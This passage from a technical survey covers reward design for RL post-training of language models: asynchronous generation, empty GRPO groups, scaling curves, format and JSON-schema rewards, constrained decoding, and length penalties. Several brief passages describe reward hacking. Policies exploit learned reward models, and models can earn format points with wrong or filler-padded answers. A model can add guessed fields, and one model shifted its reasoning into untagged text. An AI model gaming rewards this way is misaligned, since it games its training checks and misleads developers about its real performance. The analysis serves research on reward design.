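Asynchronous training updates the policy on some GPUs while others keep generating responses. In two reported runs, most of the hardware was used for generation. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports using 16 GPUs for generation and 8 for updates. *Olmo 3* reports using seven machines for generation and two for updates to train its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Because the two update machines were often idle, generation used about 14 times as much computation as training.

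The drawback of asynchronous training is that an older version of the policy writes some of the answers. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that longer delays make optimisation harder, and *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns of a bias towards shorter and easier examples. Qin and colleagues kept training synchronous for such reasons. They used the first answer in each group to predict how long the others would be and started the long ones early, which raised throughput by 44% to 104%.

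Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether staleness lowers final quality. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, they compared two asynchronous schemes. One trains on large batches from an older policy. The other sends each new version of the policy to the generating GPUs immediately, even in the middle of an answer. Both approached about the same final accuracy, but the second needed less computation. It worked best when updates could run up to eight steps ahead of generation. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) uses the same approach and discards answers that span too many versions of the policy. Moderate staleness therefore seems acceptable, at least for mathematics problems with a single reward for correctness.

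### Groups that teach nothing

A group with equal rewards gives no training signal, so the time spent writing its answers is wasted. For a pass-or-fail reward that the model earns with probability $p$, the chance of such an empty group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, this is under 1% when the model succeeds half the time, 43% when it succeeds 90% of the time, and 92% at 99%.

In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each before training. For 51.4% of the problems, all eight answers were right or all were wrong. This share can also grow as the model improves. In *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), it rose from 53.6% early in a run to 61.8% late in the run.

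Larger groups help, but they cost more. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives the group size needed for the average update to come within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its value for very large groups:

$$G \gtrsim \frac{1}{8\,\varepsilon\, p(1-p)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, ten answers are enough when $p = 0.5$, but 28 are needed when $p = 0.1$ and about 128 when $p = 0.02$.

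DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards empty groups and generates more until the batch is full. If half the groups are empty, it has to generate twice as many. Koyluoglu's method instead predicts which problems will produce mixed results. It sorts problems into nine bins by the starting model's success rate, tracks how much rewards vary in each bin, and favours the bins where they vary most. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy. The method's best accuracy was 42.9%, compared with 41.6% when problems were chosen at random and 37.5% for the starting model. The gain is modest and was measured on a small model with two runs per setting.

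Leaving empty groups in the batch can also do harm, because a KL penalty still acts on them. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied and measured the gradients. As the variation fell, the gradient from the reward shrank, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed the same. When rewards varied little, updates mostly pushed the model towards stock reasoning that ignored the prompt.

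*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends a reward with a range of values as one way to avoid ties. Adding a second objective also reduces ties. Suppose answers are correct 90% of the time and, independently, have valid structure 90% of the time. With eight answers per group, all the rewards tie in 43% of groups if only correctness is scored, and in about 19% if the two scores are added. But all eight answers still have the same correctness score in 43% of groups, so the extra updates there concern only structure. A constraint that answers rarely violate has the same problem, because in most groups every answer has zero cost.

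### How results grow with computation

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what further training buys. They fitted the share of correct answers on held-out problems, $R$, to an S-shaped curve in the amount of computation $C$:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting level, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute needed for half the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness of the curve. If $B = 2$, reaching 90% of the gain takes three times $C_{\text{mid}}$ and reaching 99% takes about ten times. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run on an 8-billion-parameter model closely predicted the run's result at 100,000 GPU-hours.

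Some choices changed the highest accuracy that training could reach, while others mainly changed how quickly it got there. Raising the length cap from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to higher final accuracy, so someone relying on a short trial could wrongly choose the lower cap. Length penalties mostly affected efficiency. Using 8, 16, 24 or 32 answers per prompt made almost no difference when the total number of answers was fixed.

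*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs end long before the plateau, so a straight line in the logarithm of computation fits just as well. Both curves reliably predicted results in mathematics up to about twice the computation used to fit them, but predictions for coding and planning varied more. The straight line cannot hold indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Reflection trained Beam on over 100 million answers and saw no plateau. The training used about 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, which is roughly 7 million GPU-hours, or four GPU-minutes per answer.

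These curves measure success at a task. Khatri and colleagues also trained on mathematics and code together, and performance on both improved predictably, but each answer still had only one goal. So the curves do not predict how faithfulness and speed would change if a model were trained on both for ten times as long.

### What each further objective adds

A program that compares an answer with a known result takes almost no compute. A learned reward model scores each answer in one pass. A *judge*, a language model prompted to assess the answer, usually has to generate its verdict token by token. Khatri and colleagues used batches of 768 answers, so three objectives with one judge call each would need 2,304 calls per batch. Scoring every step multiplies the number of calls. In one baseline in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), a judge scores the agent's stated beliefs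 on two criteria at every turn. At ten turns per answer, a batch of 768 would need at least 7,680 calls. When a call fails, that baseline uses the batch average instead, which lets training continue but gives no information about the answer.

Developers reduce the number of judge calls by first running checks that take little compute. For web-search questions, Reflection gave full reward to answers that exactly matched the reference and no reward to missing or overlong answers, and sent only the rest to a judge. For reports and spreadsheets, a judge with access to tools opened the files, checked calculations and sources, and scored each criterion separately, while another judge looked for cheating.

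Besta and colleagues point out that scoring can overlap with generation, because a judge can assess finished answers while the policy is still writing long ones. Waiting for tools can overlap with generation too. In the *EfficientRollout* batch, 20 seconds of web searches would not delay the batch if they were for an answer that otherwise finished after 13 seconds, but they would if they were for the slowest answer. How long an objective delays the batch therefore depends on which answers it slows down as well as on the number of calls.

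The update takes no more compute with several objectives than with one if the method combines their scores first. All the advantages for an answer multiply the same gradient, so the algorithm can add them and run one backward pass. Some methods need each objective's gradient separately. MGDA, for example, uses them to look for a direction that improves every objective at once. Lu and Jiang (2026) report in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* that GAPO, a method for language models, requires one backward pass per objective.

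With three objectives and a shared forward pass, the update takes seven units of work instead of three. In Qin and colleagues' workloads, the extra work would lengthen an iteration by 13% to 41%. Storing each extra gradient for a 7-billion-parameter model would take another 14 GB.

### One score for a long answer

More GPUs can shorten the wait for answers and judges, but they do not add information to a score. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 14,628, the average in *Olmo 3*. Three such results carry up to three bits, but their sum has only four possible values, so it carries at most two. This is why the faithful answer A and the fast answer B tied.

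GRPO gives every step in an answer the same advantage, which is also wrong for many individual steps. Yu and colleagues had a language model judge each reasoning step in answers to 500 mathematics problems, without telling it whether the final answer was right. Training would have discouraged the 51.5% of steps in wrong answers that the model judged correct, and encouraged the 6.6% of steps in correct answers that it judged wrong.

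These figures overstate the lasting damage. A correct step that appears equally often in right and wrong answers is encouraged about as often as it is discouraged, so the effects cancel over many samples. The updates are still noisy, but developers can reduce the noise by generating more answers. Koyluoglu notes that more answers cannot help with a problem the model never solves, because every group is then empty.

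A critic can reduce the noise, which is a reason to keep PPO despite the memory it needs, but the critic learns from the same final scores and so adds no new information. Separate scores for each sentence, like those of Wu and colleagues, do add information, but someone or something has to check each sentence. Reflection's judges produced similarly detailed scores for reports and spreadsheets, but the training reward combined them and kept only whether the result passed a threshold.

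## Structure as a checkable reward, from 2025

Checking an answer's structure as well as its result gives more information for training, and a program can do both with little extra computation. The structure check often makes the result check possible, because a grader has to find the final answer before comparing it with the known one. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a reasoning model trained this way in January 2025. By the end of that year, *Think Natively* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) described the format reward, which is given for correct structure, as commonly used.

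### DeepSeek-R1's three rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, was trained by reinforcement learning without supervised examples of reasoning. Its reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a format score, weighted equally. The accuracy score came from comparing the final answer with the known result or running code against tests. The format score rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large runs. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

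The format check covered only the tags, and R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

If 900 of 1,000 words are in the target language, the answer earns another 0.9. DeepSeek tested this term separately on a model with 7 billion parameters. The language became less consistent during training without the term but stayed consistent with it. Adding the term left mathematics scores comparable and coding scores slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the text was easier to read.

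### How much later reports pay for form

*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, uses a gate. An answer without the required tags, or without its final result in the specified place, gets 0 and no further grading. A well-formed answer gets 0.1, and a correct one gets another 0.9. If a classifier finds the same language in the problem, the reasoning and the answer, the reward rises by 0.1. (A length penalty can subtract up to 0.1.)

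*ReasonXL* (Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues, 2026) adds the terms with weights of 1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for language and 0.1 for format, and includes a penalty for repetition. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) gives one point each for accuracy and format. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) adds or subtracts 2 points for correctness and 1 for format. *R3S* (2026) gives 0.1 for passing every check on form and 1 if the answer is also correct. *LANG* (2026) gives no reward unless the format, language and answer are all correct.

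The table puts these rewards on one scale and leaves out length and repetition penalties. "Form" includes language in recipes that include a score for it. The last column gives the fraction of the full improvement that a model can get by fixing the form of a wrong answer.

| Recipe | Bad form, wrong answer | Good form, wrong answer | Good form, right answer | Paid for form alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
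| *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* | −3 | −1 | 3 | 33% |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 23% |
| *Magistral* | 0 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 18% |
| *R3S* | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% |
| *LANG* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |

The reports give little evidence on how much these terms reduce accuracy. Mistral says its language reward left reasoning performance intact. Its model scored 4.3 to 9.9 points lower on translated AIME problems than on the English ones, but the starting model had a similar gap. Gurgurov and colleagues got their models to reason entirely in the target language. One model's average score on Spanish tasks fell from 69.9 to 51.7 after supervised training, then rose to 57.6 after reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues cite a case in which a language reward stopped a model from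 drifting out of the user's language but greatly reduced its accuracy. DeepSeek's separate test, the cleanest of these comparisons, found a small drop in accuracy.

Giving structure a larger weight can make it worse. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a model to write formal descriptions of workflows, scored on syntax, meaning and ease of understanding. The syntax score was 0.926 with equal weights but fell to 0.662 when syntax received 60% of the weight, and the model settled into a narrow set of outputs that mostly broke the format's rules. This was one configuration on one task, but it is a reason to test a weight before relying on it.

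Some developers no longer need a separate reward term for format. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon training recipe that begins with 9 million supervised examples, which establish the format. When reinforcement learning on code began, 98% to 100% of answers already used the required code block, so the developers added no format penalty. Format still affected the reward because the grader ran only the code inside the block, so an answer without one could not pass the tests.

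### Four levels of checking

Tags are the easiest structure to check. Software that reads a model's output usually needs more structure than tags, and a developer can check the output at four levels. Suppose a system must return an answer and the page that supports it, as a JSON object with a text field `answer` and an integer field `page`. The correct values are "30 days" and 12.

| Level | Output that passes this level but fails the next |
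|---|---|
| The required tags are present | the right tags around `{"answer": "30 days"`, with no closing brace |
| The text parses as JSON | `{"answer": "30 days", "page": "twelve"}` |
| The object satisfies the schema | `{"answer": "30 days", "page": 3}` |
| The field values are right | none |

The first three checks need only the output and the rules, while the fourth needs a reference answer or a judge. In the four-answer example, B passed the structure check although it contained made-up information.

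*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, describes training that reaches the third level. Alongside tasks in code, mathematics and tool use, it includes prompts whose answers are graded by validation against a JSON schema. The gap between the third and fourth levels can be large. In *SO-Bench*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to extract information from images into a given schema. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, satisfied the schema 97.7% of the time but got every field right in only 18.9% of cases, even when approximate matches counted as correct. Some mismatches were reasonable answers in different words, so the true gap is somewhat smaller.

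### RL-Struct's five weighted terms

Hu and Wu (2025), in *RL-Struct*, put several levels into one weighted sum. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to write recipes as JSON, using GRPO and the reward

$$R = R_{\text{valid}} + R_{\text{keys}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{format}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{content}} + 0.1\,R_{\text{length}}$$

The first term is 1 if the text parses, and the second is 1 if every required field name appears. The format term gives up to 0.8 for a labelled code block. The content term measures word overlap with a reference recipe, and the length term subtracts a little if the output is too short or too long.

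| Version of Qwen3-4B | Valid JSON | Structural accuracy | Content accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 72.1% | 65.4% | 80.0% | 90.8 |
| All five rewards | 92.1% | 89.7% | 84.5% | 90.6 |
| Without the validity reward | 68.3% | 85.2% | 83.0% | – |
| Without the field-name reward | 90.5% | 45.6% | 85.0% | – |
| Masking instead of these rewards | 100.0% | 99.8% | 79.5% | 15.2 |

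Validity and field names each needed their own reward, because removing either reward mainly damaged the property it measured. Neither removal changed content accuracy by more than 1.5 points.

The model learned in stages, although the reward formula never changed. Validity rose quickly over the first 100 steps, and most of the gain in content came in the next 150. Hu and Wu attribute this order to the larger weights on structure, but they did not measure the gradients or try other weights. Syntax may be easier to learn than content. GRPO would also produce this order by itself, because once every answer in a group parses, the validity scores are equal and only the other terms affect the advantages.

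Hu and Wu's results need some caution. They report a PPO baseline trained with LoRA, but their limitations section lists that baseline as missing. They also used a single fixed schema for recipes and acknowledge that the model may struggle with an entirely new one.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised training on SO-Bench

Feng and colleagues tested a harder version of the problem, with thousands of schemas, some of them deeply nested. Their reward also combines levels, but it multiplies where Hu and Wu add. With $m$ for the share of fields that match the reference, it is

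$$R = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{if the output is not valid JSON} \\ m^2 & \text{if it satisfies the schema} \\ 0.8\,m^2 & \text{if it is valid JSON but breaks the schema} \end{cases}$$

An output with half its fields right earns 0.25 if it satisfies the schema and 0.20 if it does not. The training used mirror descent policy optimisation, a policy-gradient method, on an internal model with 3 billion parameters.

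| Training | Satisfies schema | Fields right | Every field right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7% | 45.6% | 4.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, 14,000 examples | 72.0% | 47.1% | 4.9% |
| Supervised, 14,000 examples | 81.3% | 54.9% | 6.5% |
| Supervised, 50,000 examples | 85.8% | 56.5% | 7.1% |
| Supervised, 50,000, then reinforcement learning | 86.6% | 56.9% | 6.9% |

Reinforcement learning raised schema validity by 13 points, but supervised training on the same examples raised it by nearly 23. After the larger supervised run, reinforcement learning added less than a point. Feng and colleagues suggest that a small model learns less from its own attempts than from the outputs of much stronger models, which supplied the answers for supervised training.

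Two details of the experiment may have widened the difference. The same pipeline produced the training answers and the benchmark's reference answers, so supervised training could also teach the pipeline's conventions, such as how to phrase a text field. The reward also gave the model little incentive to follow the schema. When about 46% of fields were right, which was the starting model's average, satisfying the schema added only 0.04 to the reward.

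In Hu and Wu's experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning did far better than supervised training. The experiment used a single schema and gave a full point for valid syntax. The two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model reliable on a fixed format, and that supervised examples are the better starting point when schemas vary and the model is small.

### Well-formed answers with missing content

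In Hu and Wu's table, the model trained without the field-name reward still received the validity reward, and 90.5% of its outputs parsed, but fewer than half had the required structure. Some recipes left out the cooking steps. Content accuracy rose slightly to 85.0%, so a developer who looked only at validity and content would have missed the problem. Even the full reward can give a bad output a high score, since an output with perfect form and no correct content receives 2.4 of a possible 2.9 points.

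*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) analyses rewards that are higher for a wrong answer if it is in the right format. It concludes that the model will tend to exploit them when the format is easy and the problem is hard. Making the reward for well-formed wrong answers negative does not solve this, because training responds to differences between rewards. Zhang and colleagues, for example, give −1 for bad form and 0 for a well-formed wrong answer, so good form still raises the reward by a full point.

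A small format weight may not help either. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a problem the model cannot solve, and four of them have the right format. If the format reward is 0.1, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as with a format reward of 1. Mistral avoids this by subtracting the group's mean without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The all-or-nothing reward in *LANG* also avoids it, but the model then learns nothing from such a group.

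Some teams add checks against particular shortcuts. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* requires at least 100 characters of reasoning, so that a model cannot get the format point with an almost empty section, though 100 characters of filler would still pass. The multiplication used by Feng and colleagues is a stronger check, because valid JSON with no correct fields scores zero. But their match score does not penalise extra fields, so where the schema allows them, a model could add guesses without lowering its reward.

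JetBrains had the opposite problem with a version of Mellum2 that was meant to answer briefly without a reasoning section. During reinforcement learning, the model began to reason at length in the answer itself, without tags. JetBrains reduced the reward for correct answers that contained many words such as "wait" and "hmm". Near the end of training, the average mathematics answer had 0.6 of these words, compared with 7.3 without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters differed less, at 0.21 compared with 0.75, which implies that the penalty also made answers about a third as long.

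### Masking invalid tokens

With constrained decoding, the model does not need to learn the syntax. In Hu and Wu's experiment, masking with the Outlines library made every output valid, while about 8% of outputs from the model trained with all five rewards still failed to parse. Masking was also six times slower in this test of one library on one task. The masked model's content accuracy was 5 points lower than the reward-trained model's, but the masked model had not received the same reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was only half a point below the supervised model's, which is within the margin of error.

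A mask can change content because it removes disallowed tokens without accounting for how the model would have continued after them. Suppose a field accepts only "yes" or "no". The model gives a probability of 0.7 to "probably", 0.2 to "no" and 0.1 to "yes", and would almost always follow "probably" with "yes". With "probably" masked, the model answers "no" two times out of three.

Feng and colleagues compared six commercial models with and without their providers' structured-output modes. All six got a smaller share of fields correct with the mode on, by 1.7 to 5.1 percentage points. Schema validity also fell for four of them, which could not happen with a perfect mask, so the services may differ from ordinary prompting in ways other than masking. Their task was extraction from images and Hu and Wu's was recipe writing, so neither experiment shows whether masking harms long chains of reasoning.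 But a mask that starts at the first token can prevent the model from working through a problem before it answers. Developers can avoid that by applying the mask only to the final answer, or by putting a free-text reasoning field first in the schema.

A mask makes sense when a single malformed output would break the software, or when the schema changes between requests, because a mask adapts without retraining. A reward makes sense for properties that a grammar cannot express, such as correct values or reasoning in the user's language, and for fixed formats where masking is too slow and the software can retry an occasional failure. A system that needs both strict syntax and accurate values can use a mask to enforce the syntax and a reward to train for accuracy, a combination that Hu and Wu proposed but did not test.

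If the mask is also active during training, every completed answer parses, so a validity reward has no effect and the reward can be based on the values alone. The trainer must then apply the same mask when it computes probabilities. In the earlier example, masking raised the probability of an opening brace from 0.3 to 0.75. A trainer that ignored the mask would compute a ratio of 0.4 before making any update, far outside PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2.

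## Length and latency as reward terms, from 2025

A program can count tokens even more easily than it can parse JSON. But valid JSON is always better than broken JSON, while a shorter answer is better only if it is still right, and that condition causes most of the problems with rewarding brevity.

Brevity became an objective because models trained only for correct answers write far more than they need. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer earns the same reward with 50 tokens as with 2,000. GRPO adds another bias because it averages over the tokens of each answer, so it penalises each token of a wrong 8,000-token answer half as much as each token of a wrong 4,000-token one. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, for brevity. Its average answer to the easiest problems in MATH-500, a test of competition mathematics, fell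 from 2,814 tokens to 603, and it still got 97.7% of those problems right.

Long reasoning can also go wrong. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that wrote over 32,000 tokens on a number theory problem, lapsed into strings of digits and never reached an answer. After training under a token budget, the model solved the problem in 2,692 tokens.

### Five length rewards

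Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5, from January 2025, used a linear penalty relative to the group. If $\ell_i$ is the length of answer $i$, its length score is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

where the minimum and maximum come from the answers to the same prompt. A right answer receives $s_i$, and a wrong one receives $s_i$ only if it is negative. Short wrong answers therefore earn no bonus, but long ones lose points.

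L1, which Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck published in March 2025, puts a target length $n^*$ in the prompt and uses the reward

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - \ell|$$

with $\alpha = 0.0003$. Someone using the model can then ask for 500 tokens of reasoning or 3,000. Missing the target by more than 3,333 tokens costs more than a right answer earns.

DAPO, the variant of GRPO that discards empty groups, puts a soft margin of $M$ tokens before the maximum length:

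$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \ell \leq L_{\max} - M \\ \dfrac{L_{\max} - M - \ell}{M} & \text{if } L_{\max} - M < \ell \leq L_{\max} \\ -1 & \text{if } \ell > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The published run had a maximum of 20,480 tokens and a margin of 4,096, so length cost nothing up to 16,384 tokens.

The Nanbeige LLM Lab, part of the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes a penalty that depends on difficulty in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026). Each problem has a fixed budget $b$, the median length of correct answers from earlier versions of the model. The reward is

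$$R = r - \alpha\, p\; \text{clip}\left(\frac{\ell - b}{L_{\max} - b},\, 0,\, 1\right)$$

where $p$ is the share of the group's answers that are right. On a problem that the model always solves, going over budget costs the full amount. On one that it never solves, length costs nothing. Training also alternates between phases with the penalty and phases without it, to preserve exploration.

*HMPO* pays for brevity only when the answer is correct. Its budget $b$ is the median length of the correct answers in the current group, and its reward is

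$$R = \begin{cases} \min\left(1,\; \cos\dfrac{\pi \ell}{2b} + 0.8\right) & \text{if correct and } \ell < b \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The table applies the five formulas to one group of four answers, two right and two wrong. The maximum length is 8,000 tokens, and every target, budget or margin starts at 4,000. Kimi's length score has a weight of 1, and $\alpha$ in the difficulty-based penalty is 0.5.

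| Reward | Right, 2,000 tokens | Right, 6,000 tokens | Wrong, 2,000 tokens | Wrong, 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear within the group (Kimi k1.5) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Target in the prompt (L1) | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Soft margin (DAPO) | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Scaled by success rate | 1 | 0.875 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Correct answers only, below the median | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

L1 penalises the two lengths equally because both miss the target by 2,000 tokens. Apart from this tie, the last row is the only one in which length never affects the reward for a wrong answer.

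The cosine reward in *HMPO* is closer to a step than to the gentle decay the paper describes. The reward stays at 1 until an answer reaches 87% of the budget, falls to 0.8 just below the budget, and then drops to zero. If only one answer in a group is correct, its length is the median for correct answers, so it gets no reward and the model doesn't learn from a rare success.

The method still worked well over short runs. *HMPO* reports that answers from Qwen3.5-9B became 46% shorter across five benchmarks, while average accuracy went from 82.82% to 82.80%. For a model with 122 billion parameters, answers became 19% shorter and accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Adding the two scores instead of multiplying them gave an average accuracy of 80.83% on the smaller model. But about half of the correct answers are always at or above the median length, so the reward keeps favouring shorter answers. Accuracy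 on a 2025 mathematics competition held until step 16 and dropped sharply after step 20, so the developers had to stop training early.

The fixed budget in *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* avoids this because the penalty disappears once every answer fits within it. The developers report higher accuracy and fewer tokens after the whole reinforcement learning pipeline, but they did not test the length term by itself.

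### How answers shrink until accuracy collapses

A model under pressure to be brief can begin to cut reasoning that it needs. Lee and colleagues studied this with GRPO, groups of 16 answers and the reward

$$R = c + 0.3\,c\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right) - \beta\,(1-c)\left(1 - \frac{\ell}{L}\right)$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They left out the length term for wrong answers by setting $\beta$ to zero, then tried three small positive values. The table gives results on MATH-500 after 1,200 steps.

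| Run | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| $\beta = 0$, first run | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| $\beta = 0$, second run | 59.6% | 591 |
| $\beta = 0.01$ | 65.8% | 901 |
| $\beta = 0.05$ | 61.8% | 991 |
| $\beta = 0.10$ | 66.2% | 1,453 |

Even a weight of 0.01 on wrong answers was followed by a collapse, though accuracy stayed well above zero. Lee and colleagues attribute the collapse to the step in which GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Length has a small but steady effect in a group with right and wrong answers, because correctness accounts for most of the spread in rewards, but length accounts for all of the spread when every answer is wrong.

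Suppose a group has four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, and the reward falls linearly with length. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether the penalty per thousand tokens is 0.1 points or 0.0001. As with the small format reward, lowering the weight does not change the advantages in such groups. *GDPO* reports a similar conclusion from a sweep of length weights. Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the advantages bounded, contrary to the stronger claim by Lee and colleagues that they diverge to infinity as the lengths become similar. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9.

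The same arithmetic applies when every answer is right, which is more common with a capable model. If the model solves a problem 20% of the time, all 16 answers in a group are wrong 2.8% of the time. All 16 are right 19% of the time at a 90% success rate, and 85% of the time at 99%. This may explain why the second run collapsed even though wrong answers had no length term.

The case against penalising wrong answers for length is weaker than it appears in the paper. In the printed formula, the $\beta$ term penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of the effect described in the explanation. According to the paper's list of formulas, another method in the comparison, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, yet it still fell to 55.8%. The clearest support for the case comes from a plain penalty of $0.3\,\ell/L$ on every answer, which ended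 at 68.0% with 561 tokens. All three runs with a positive $\beta$ collapsed, but so did one of the two with $\beta = 0$. If every run had an even chance of collapsing, all three runs with a positive $\beta$ would collapse one time in eight.

Lee and colleagues propose a correct-only bonus, ACOER, with two further safeguards. It measures length against 85% of the recent average for correct answers, with a floor of 512 tokens. It also raises the weight on brevity by 2% at a time while accuracy holds and cuts it by 5% when accuracy has dropped by more than two points over 100 steps. This is a simple relative of methods that minimise length subject to a limit on lost accuracy. (The printed bonus takes the logarithm of a negative number for answers more than 2% above the average length, so a working version needs a cap.)

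ACOER finished at 88.4% accuracy with 2,134 tokens, a 62% reduction, but accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. This result comes from a single run on a small model, and a single run of the simpler bonus would also have looked safe half the time. The paper identifies a useful warning sign of collapse, the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. In runs that later collapsed, this share was above half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, compared with less than 35% in stable runs.

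### Whether limits beat penalties

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* gives the model three problems in one prompt and 5,120 tokens for all of them. The reward is for correct answers and format, with no term for length. Tokens spent on the first problem leave fewer for the third, so the model can earn more reward by being brief on easy problems and saving tokens for hard ones.

The models also gave shorter answers when they solved one problem at a time. A 4-billion-parameter model used 16% to 32% fewer tokens on five mathematics benchmarks, and its accuracy rose on all of them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model used 40% to 63% fewer. Its accuracy rose on three benchmarks but fell from 40.0% to 33.3% on AIME 2025, a difference of two problems out of 30, and from 91.4% to 87.6% on MATH-500. The paper calls the combination of shorter answers and higher accuracy a "free lunch", which describes the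 larger model's results better than the smaller model's.

*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* tested an explicit penalty equal to length divided by the maximum length, with a weight of 2 on accuracy in one run and 5 in the other. Accuracy fell to zero, which the paper attributes to a conflict between the gradients for accuracy and length.

On problems that the model could solve, the reward favoured correct answers over empty ones. With the lower accuracy weight, a fully correct answer that used every available token scored 2, from 2 for accuracy, 1 for format and minus 1 for length. A nearly empty wrong answer scored at most 1. But a full-length attempt had a higher expected reward than a nearly empty answer only if its chance of success was above 50%, or above 20% with the higher weight. The penalty therefore favoured nearly empty answers on hard problems. The collapse on easier ones must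 have come from how training unfolded. Dividing by the standard deviation may not be the cause, since the paper's advantage formula only subtracts the mean.

The experiment did not include a correct-only bonus, a soft margin or a smaller length weight, so the paper's preference for limits remains untested against milder rewards. Hard limits can also reduce accuracy. *HMPO* reran ThinkPrune, which lowers the maximum length in training from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens, and average accuracy fell by 7.2 points on a 9-billion-parameter model and by 10.0 on a 35-billion-parameter one. ThinkPrune also shortened answers by 64% and 72%, more than *HMPO* did, and its caps were extremely tight for models whose answers averaged about 23,000 and 17,000 tokens. Although a rival team ran the comparison, it is still a clear case in which a limit reduced accuracy more than a reward for brevity did.

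The results fit better with a different distinction, between rewards that stop favouring shorter answers below some length and rewards that always favour them. A fixed budget, DAPO's margin and the Nanbeige penalty all leave a range of lengths in which a shorter answer gets no extra reward. The penalties that led to collapse had no such range, and the moving median in *HMPO* needs early stopping. Kimi k1.5 is an exception because its comparison within the group always favours shorter answers, but Moonshot added the penalty only after an initial period of training without it. No study has tested this distinction directly.

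### What a tight budget costs

Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, varied the token budget and kept the rest of the method the same. Their models give a probability to each of several listed options, reasoning first when they are unsure. The reward is the improvement in the probabilities after reasoning, minus 0.0001 for each token over the budget. A trace of 1,512 tokens with a budget of 512 therefore loses 0.1. The penalty starts at the budget, but the cut-off is 4,096 tokens.

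The table shows results for the 4-billion-parameter model. The routine test resembles the training data. The harder test, DecisionPivot, contains pairs of cases that differ in one decisive detail, and the model must get both right.

| Training | Tokens on routine test | Accuracy on routine test | Pair accuracy on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1,140 | 74.4% | 60.4% |
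| Budget of 512 | 511 | 74.6% | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 677 | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 722 | 74.8% | 59.9% |
| No length penalty | 1,186 | 74.5% | 61.7% |

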